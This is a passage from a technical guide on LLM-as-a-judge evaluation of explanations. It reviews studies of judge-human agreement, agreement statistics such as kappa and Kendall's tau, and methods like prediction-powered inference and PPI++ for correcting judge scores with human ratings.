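Researchers commonly call a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 fair. The best result only reaches the top of that range, and with 30 sets its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Examples helped Gemma and hurt Llama on both questions. Namazov and colleagues conclude that open models are not yet reliable judges in law.

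The study provides less evidence about written explanations than its subject suggests, because most of the sets were strings of text fragments such as "stated that, based". The expert rejected nine of the ten sets from one method on both questions, and seven of the ten from the other. "Support" also means something different here. The legal question was whether the fragments backed the outcome, which requires knowing what counts as a violation, whereas a fragment copied from the case would automatically pass an ordinary test of support.

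The reference judgments also came from a single expert, so nobody knows how well a second expert would have agreed on these 30 sets. In an earlier exercise, several experts decided whether individual fragments supported the outcome. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for one method's fragments and 0.53 for the other's.

Judges did much better on another expert subject when the prompt included the right answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of circuits, the parts of a language model that together carry out a particular task. The circuits came from small models built so that the role of each part is known. Larger language models ran experiments on these circuits and described what each part does.

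GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each description with the correct one and scored it 0 (wrong), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct). They also decided whether the explanation identified the circuit's overall task. The researchers kept the lower of the two scores, so a description counted as correct only if both models judged it correct. Two computer science graduate students rated the same explanations, and the researchers combined their scores the same way. For the three-level scores, they used weighted kappa, which penalises a one-level disagreement less than a two-level one.

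| What they rated | Items | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of one part | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Description of the overall task | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Plan for testing a hypothesis | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

When the prompt includes a correct description, the judge only has to compare two texts. For example, one circuit computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. A description of one of its parts correctly stated that the part produces this running fraction, but added that it attends most to the x tokens. In the correct description, the part attends equally to all earlier positions, so the description being judged received a rating of 1.

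The test plans had no such answer key, so the raters had to decide for themselves whether an experiment would confirm or refute a hypothesis. Agreement was much lower, and Khan and colleagues therefore left this criterion out of their official measures. The judges still matched the people about as well as the people matched each other. A different judge might not have helped, because the two students often disagreed even though they used the same written definitions and examples.

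The judges could also assess how faithful the explanations were to the process, because the researchers knew what each part does and put reference descriptions in the prompt. Researchers can rarely do this for models that nobody designed part by part.

### When people disagree among themselves

Disagreement between people limits the agreement that any judge can reach. In the recommender study, alpha among the participants was only between 0.043 and 0.111, depending on the prompt. Each explanation had about 17 human ratings, and averaging them removes much of the noise. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is:

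> k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

The average of 17 ratings has a reliability of 0.43 to 0.68. A judge's correlation with that average cannot exceed the square root of the average's reliability, so the limit is between about 0.66 and 0.82. Against a single participant, the limit would be between 0.21 and 0.33, so a judge compared with one untrained rater per explanation would look nearly useless even if it predicted the average opinion perfectly.

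People's ratings also varied much more than the judges' did. Wardatzky and colleagues chose some explanations that the judges had rated consistently and some on which they had differed. Among the short explanations that the judges rated most consistently, the standard deviation was 0.55 points between judges and 1.26 between people. People agreed barely more on these explanations than on the others. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor sign that people will agree, and sending human reviewers only the explanations that judges disagree on could miss many that people disagree on.

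Training can improve human agreement. Huang and colleagues got an alpha of 0.139 from crowd workers and 0.721 from students who had studied examples and passed a test, though the students may also have been more careful to begin with.

*BriefMe* (2025) covers tasks in writing legal briefs, such as summarising an argument, rather than explanations. The expert raters reached little consensus, so one of the paper's authors, who had a relevant background, scored the fairness of the experts' and the judge's ratings from 1 to 5. For argument summaries, the judge's average fairness score was 4.6, while the experts' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. One qualified reader therefore found the judge's ratings reasonable, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with independent raters, because someone can find a rating fair even if they would have given a different one.

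Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they agree with people. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) had three judges rate language models' explanations of their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely on trustworthiness, with a Pearson correlation of 0.862, but Gemma 3 27B's ratings were almost unrelated to theirs. None of the three correlated significantly with the ratings in a user study. The highest correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.100), for GPT-OSS-120B on coherence. That p-value implies only about 12 data points, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to above 0.8.

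### Weighted scores in these studies

Almost none of this evidence concerns probability-weighted scores. The table shows what each judge returned and how the researchers turned it into a score.

| Study | Judge's answer | Score compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (summaries and chat replies) | Rating or verdict | Probability-weighted average |
| Huang and colleagues | 1 to 7 | Average of three answers |
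| Wang and colleagues (irises) | 1 to 5 | Average of whole-number ratings |
| Wardatzky and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Whole-number ratings |
| Namazov and colleagues | One of two labels | The label |
| Porbeck and colleagues | Pass or fail | Each of 12 repeated labels |
| Khan and colleagues | 0 to 2, or correct or wrong | Lower of two judges' scores |

None of the explanation studies in the table compared weighted scores with the judge's most likely rating. Liu and colleagues made that comparison only on SummEval's summaries, where weighting barely changed the correlation with human ratings of consistency with the article. The closest test is in *JudgeMoE*, which included a small set of explanations among its other texts. Kim, Mun and colleagues gave explanations weighted ratings, but compared those ratings with prediction tests rather than human opinion.

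Huang and colleagues averaged three answers, which gives a rough estimate of the weighted score. If the scores varied as much as those for explanation A in the server example, the standard error of this average would be 0.78 / √3, or about 0.45 points. Calculating the weighted score from token probabilities would have avoided this error, so it might have agreed with the students slightly better.

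Weighting could help more where a judge gives nearly every explanation the same verdict. Grok passed all 24 software explanations for their next steps, but it may have assigned some a higher probability of a pass than others. The researchers could have ranked the explanations by that probability and compared the ranking with the share of participants who passed each one. Weighting would probably have made less difference in the legal study, because the judges often seemed unable to determine whether the fragments established a violation.

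## Checking and correcting judge scores with human ratings

A judge may be good enough to rank systems but not to estimate an average score or filter individual explanations, so each use needs its own check.

### Choosing a statistic

| Use of the scores | What has to be right | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | The order of the systems' average scores | The judge's average error for each system separately |
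| Estimating an average | The level of the scores | The average error (judge minus person) and its margin of error |
| Filtering single explanations | Each decision at the cutoff | The share of accepted explanations that people would reject, and the reverse |

Suppose a judge rates 500 explanations from each of two systems. It scores 0.3 points too high on average, and its random errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. The 0.3-point bias cancels when we compare the systems, and the random error in each average is about 0.8 / √500, or 0.04 points. The ranking is at risk only if the average error differs between the systems, for example because one writes longer explanations and the judge overrates long ones.

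Averaging does not help in this way when a judge is used as a filter. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the explanations that people would accept and rejects 70% of those that people would reject. If 600 of 1,000 explanations are acceptable, the judge accepts 540 of them and 120 bad ones, so 18% of what it accepts is bad. If only 200 are acceptable, it accepts 180 good explanations and 240 bad ones, so 57% of what it accepts is bad. The judge is the same in both cases, so its performance as a filter on one mix of explanations is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

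### Ties and Kendall's tau

The versions of Kendall's tau treat ties differently, so they can rank two judges differently. Suppose a person ranks ten explanations without ties, which makes 45 pairs. A judge that gives the person's top-ranked explanation a 5 and the other nine a 4 orders nine pairs correctly and ties the other 36.

| Version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tau | 9 / 45 | 0.20 |
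| Tie-adjusted tau | 9 / √(9 × 45) | 0.45 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which ignores tied pairs | 9 / 9 | 1.00 |

A second judge ties none of the 45 pairs and orders 32 correctly and 13 incorrectly. It scores 0.42 on all three versions of tau, which is higher than the first judge on simple tau but lower on the other two. Comparisons of judges should therefore use the same version throughout and report how many pairs each judge ties.

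### When nearly every rating is the same

Cohen's kappa can be negative even when two raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract legal issues from Italian tax judgments, and two experts in tax law rated the results. Both rated the form of the same 28 summaries from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11.

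The published averages fit only one pattern. One expert gave four 4s, the other gave two 4s to different summaries, and all the other ratings were 5s. With so many 5s, the experts would match 80.6% of the time by chance, slightly more often than they did:

> kappa = (0.786 − 0.806) / (1 − 0.806) = −0.11

Kappa would have been 0.26 if the two experts had both given a 4 to exactly one summary, and 0.63 if they had both given a 4 to two. Kappa is not much use on its own when one summary can change it this much.

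Piccioli and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that assumes less agreement by chance when one rating dominates. It was 0.98 for the same ratings. This fairly describes how closely the experts agreed, but the sample contained no badly written summaries, so it didn't test whether they could identify one. Porbeck and colleagues' test with software explanations had a similar limitation. Researchers can report exact agreement, agreement within one point and the share of each rating alongside kappa, and can deliberately add some weak explanations to the sample. Those explanations should not count towards an estimate of the average score.

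### The human ceiling

A judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret when compared with people's agreement with one another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5 judge rated work that people had produced with chatbots. Its ratings correlated with those of human raters about as well as the human raters' ratings correlated with each other.

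Han and colleagues turned this comparison into a test in *Judge's Verdict*. Three trained annotators and 54 models scored the same 1,994 answers against reference answers. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models reached it. The second step asks whether the judge falls within the spread of the human raters:

> z = (judge's average kappa with people − people's average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the people's kappas

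Twenty-three models had a z between −1 and 1, which counts as human-like. Another four scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators typically agreed with each other.

The standard deviation rests on only three pairs of annotators. Based on the published figures, it is between about 0.02 and 0.03, so a judge can fail because its kappa is a few hundredths too low. If the annotators were less consistent, the standard deviation could be large enough for a poor judge to pass. The number of models that pass also depends on the cutoff. It is 18 with a cutoff of 0.5 instead of 1, and 33 with a cutoff of 1.96.

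The baseline is also unclear. Han and colleagues report an average human kappa of 0.801, but one Qwen3 model has a kappa of 0.780 and a z of −0.04, which implies an average of about 0.78. They write that the average varies with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only pairs of people, so it would give the same average for every judge.

### Could the judge replace a rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a judge is as good a choice as another human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 texts.

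1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each text, check whether the judge or the omitted rater comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close, and the same share for the omitted rater.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human work and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
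5. Repeat this for every rater and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people rate explanation A 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives it a 3. When the third person is left out, the judge's 3 matches both remaining ratings, so the judge wins. When the first person is left out, the judge and that person gave the same rating, so they tie.

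None of the six models from 2024 passed on the SummEval summaries with a plain prompt, but two passed when the prompt included four rated examples. On individual criteria, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency with the article, the criterion closest to support.

The step 3 share, averaged over raters, can also be used to compare judges, but it can mislead when one rating is much more common than the others. On SummEval it was higher for Mistral 7B (0.62) than for GPT-4o (0.48), although Mistral 7B's ratings correlated much less with people's (0.12 versus 0.54). Weighted scores need rounding before this test, because if all three people give an explanation a 5, a judge with a weighted score of 4.9 counts as worse than each of them.

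The test compares raters one at a time, so each person has to rate many of the texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap over many resamples. The judge passes if the increase in disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, is reliably below 10%. For example, if the human ratings have an alpha of 0.60, the alpha after the swap has to be reliably above 0.56.

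They tested 18 models on 20 collections of texts, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 35% of 201 combinations when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on the most collections, 16 of the 20. About 100 items were often enough for a pass.

A judge could fail the test even when people agreed closely with one another. On the Loneliness collection, people had an alpha of 0.90, but swapping in a judge's ratings cut it to between 0.18 and 0.61. When human agreement is very low, the test becomes too easy because it permits a larger rise in disagreement. In simulations, random ratings started to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is 0.2 or above. The people who rated film recommendations for Wardatzky and colleagues agreed less than that, so a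 pass on those ratings would mean little.

### Correcting an average

A judge that cannot replace a human rater may still help to estimate an average rating. Suppose the judge gives 1,000 explanations a mean score of 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. People and the judge both rate another 100 explanations, chosen at random from the same source. On these, the judge's scores average 0.3 points higher than the human ratings, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8.

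> corrected mean = 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6
>
> standard error = √(0.7² / 1,000 + 0.8² / 100) = √(0.00049 + 0.0064) = 0.083

The 95% interval runs from about 3.44 to 3.76. Without the correction, the interval would be 3.86 to 3.94, which is much narrower but centred on the wrong value.

The human sample contributes 93% of the variance. Even with unlimited further judge ratings, the standard error would fall only to 0.080. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 320 explanations rated by people.

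This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the corrected estimate is unbiased at any sample size. A bad judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The estimate can even be less precise than one based on the 100 human ratings alone.

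A refinement called PPI++ deals with this. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in this form:

> estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on the 1,000 − judge's mean on the 100)

Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human ratings. Researchers choose the λ that gives the lowest variance, so a judge whose scores correlate poorly with human ratings gets little weight. The table shows the standard errors in the example for two possible spreads of the human ratings.

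| Standard deviation of human ratings | Correlation between judge and people | 100 human ratings alone | Simple correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.082 |

In the first row, the simple correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge. Even PPI++ reduces the standard error by only about 9% there, and by 18% in the second row. When a judge correlates only moderately with people, 1,000 of its ratings save less human work than one might expect.

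### Correcting a pass rate

Someone may want the share of explanations that deserve at least a 4, rather than the average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this kind of share with a formula from medical screening:

> true share = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good explanations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it rejects. The judge in the filtering example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it accepts 60% of the explanations, the true share of good explanations is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%.

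The formula still works if the human sample contains a different mix of good and bad explanations. Suppose 75% of the sample is good. The judge then accepts 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of it, so its average error on the sample is zero. Subtracting that average error would leave the estimate at 60%, while the formula still gives the correct 50%. The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

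It may be better to have people rate the explanations directly than to have them check the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when using the judge reduces the variance of the estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85, even with unlimited judge ratings. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval.

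The method also extends to rating scales, where it corrects the number of texts at each level. In a simulation with six levels, a judge that overused the middle of the scale put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that should have had 250, and the correction brought the estimate to 265. A five-level scale requires 20 error rates. If only three explanations in the human sample deserve a 1, the error rates for that level are estimated from those three.

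### When correction fails

The average correction requires the explanations that people rate to resemble the rest. If people rate only short explanations because those take less time, the correction will miss any bias towards long ones. Choosing the explanations at random prevents this.

Comparisons between systems can be wrong even when the correction works for one of them. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points.

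| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Screening formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Screening formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at checking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect judge. The screening formula divides by J, so it magnified the mismatch and made the comparison worse than no correction. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead. These verdicts were on short factual answers, but a judge could also find one system's explanations harder to check than another's, so a comparison needs human ratings of explanations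 from each system.

A new version of the judge model also needs a new correction. Suppose an upgrade lowers the judge's mean from 3.9 to 3.4. Subtracting the old error of 0.3 gives 3.1, but the correct mean is still 3.6. The researcher can run the new judge on the 100 explanations that people have already rated, find that it now scores 0.2 points too low, and add 0.2 to its mean without collecting new human ratings. The same check is needed after a change to the prompt or the scale.

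Correcting the average does little for a single explanation. Even after 0.3 is subtracted from every score, the errors in the example have a standard deviation of 0.8. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each G-Eval score. In the simplest version, researchers look at the errors on a human-rated sample and find the size that 90% of them do not exceed. If the errors are roughly normal, this is about 1.3 points here. An explanation with a corrected score of 4.0 then has an interval from 2.7 to 5, which includes ratings of 3, 4 and 5. If the cutoff is 4, this interval is too wide to accept the explanation with confidence, so a person should probably review it.

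The 90% is an average over explanations like those in the sample, and intervals for an unusual kind of explanation may miss more often.

### When people disagree

These corrections take the human rating as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, but this is often untrue when people rate explanations.

Unclear instructions cause some disagreement, such as when one person gives explanation B in the server example a 4 and another gives it a 5. Averaging the two ratings hides the problem, so it is better to add a rule on inference to the instructions for both the people and the judge, then collect the ratings again.

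On other criteria, people may disagree for good reasons. An explanation can be clear to an engineer and baffling to a customer, so it has no single right score for clarity. The average depends on the mix of engineers and customers in the sample, so separate averages for each group are more informative. Omar and colleagues simulated raters from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test, so passing does not show that a judge represents everyone. They suggest running the test within each group. If the groups are unknown, a stricter version of the test also fails a judge that makes the ratings agree more than people's own ratings do.

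Human ratings can also be biased, and using them to correct judge scores carries that bias into the final score. Morabito and colleagues had 162 people work with a chatbot after reading a description of it that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. People who had read the flattering description still rated the chatbot somewhat higher after using it, although the description made no difference to the quality of the work. People who rate explanations should therefore not know which system or person wrote them.

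### What to report

A report of judge scores should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the scoring and judge how far to trust it.

| Item | Details to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model name, dates of the runs, temperature and reasoning settings |
| Prompt | Full text, including level descriptions, examples and the evidence supplied |
| Scale | Range, direction and any cutoff |
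| Score extraction | Written rating or weighted score; for a weighted score, which tokens counted, whether the probabilities were renormalised, and how much probability fell outside the ratings |
| Orderings | Order of levels, criteria and texts, and whether scores are averages over several orders |
| Runs | Number of runs per explanation, how the researchers combined them, and the spread between runs |
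| Human check | Who rated, how many explanations, how the researchers chose them, agreement among people, and agreement between people and the judge |

Fiedler adds that researchers should report whether the scores are raw or corrected and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system compared. In the worked example, the main result could read: "Mean support was 3.6 (95% interval 3.4 to 3.8), corrected from a raw judge mean of 3.9 using 100 randomly chosen explanations that people also rated."
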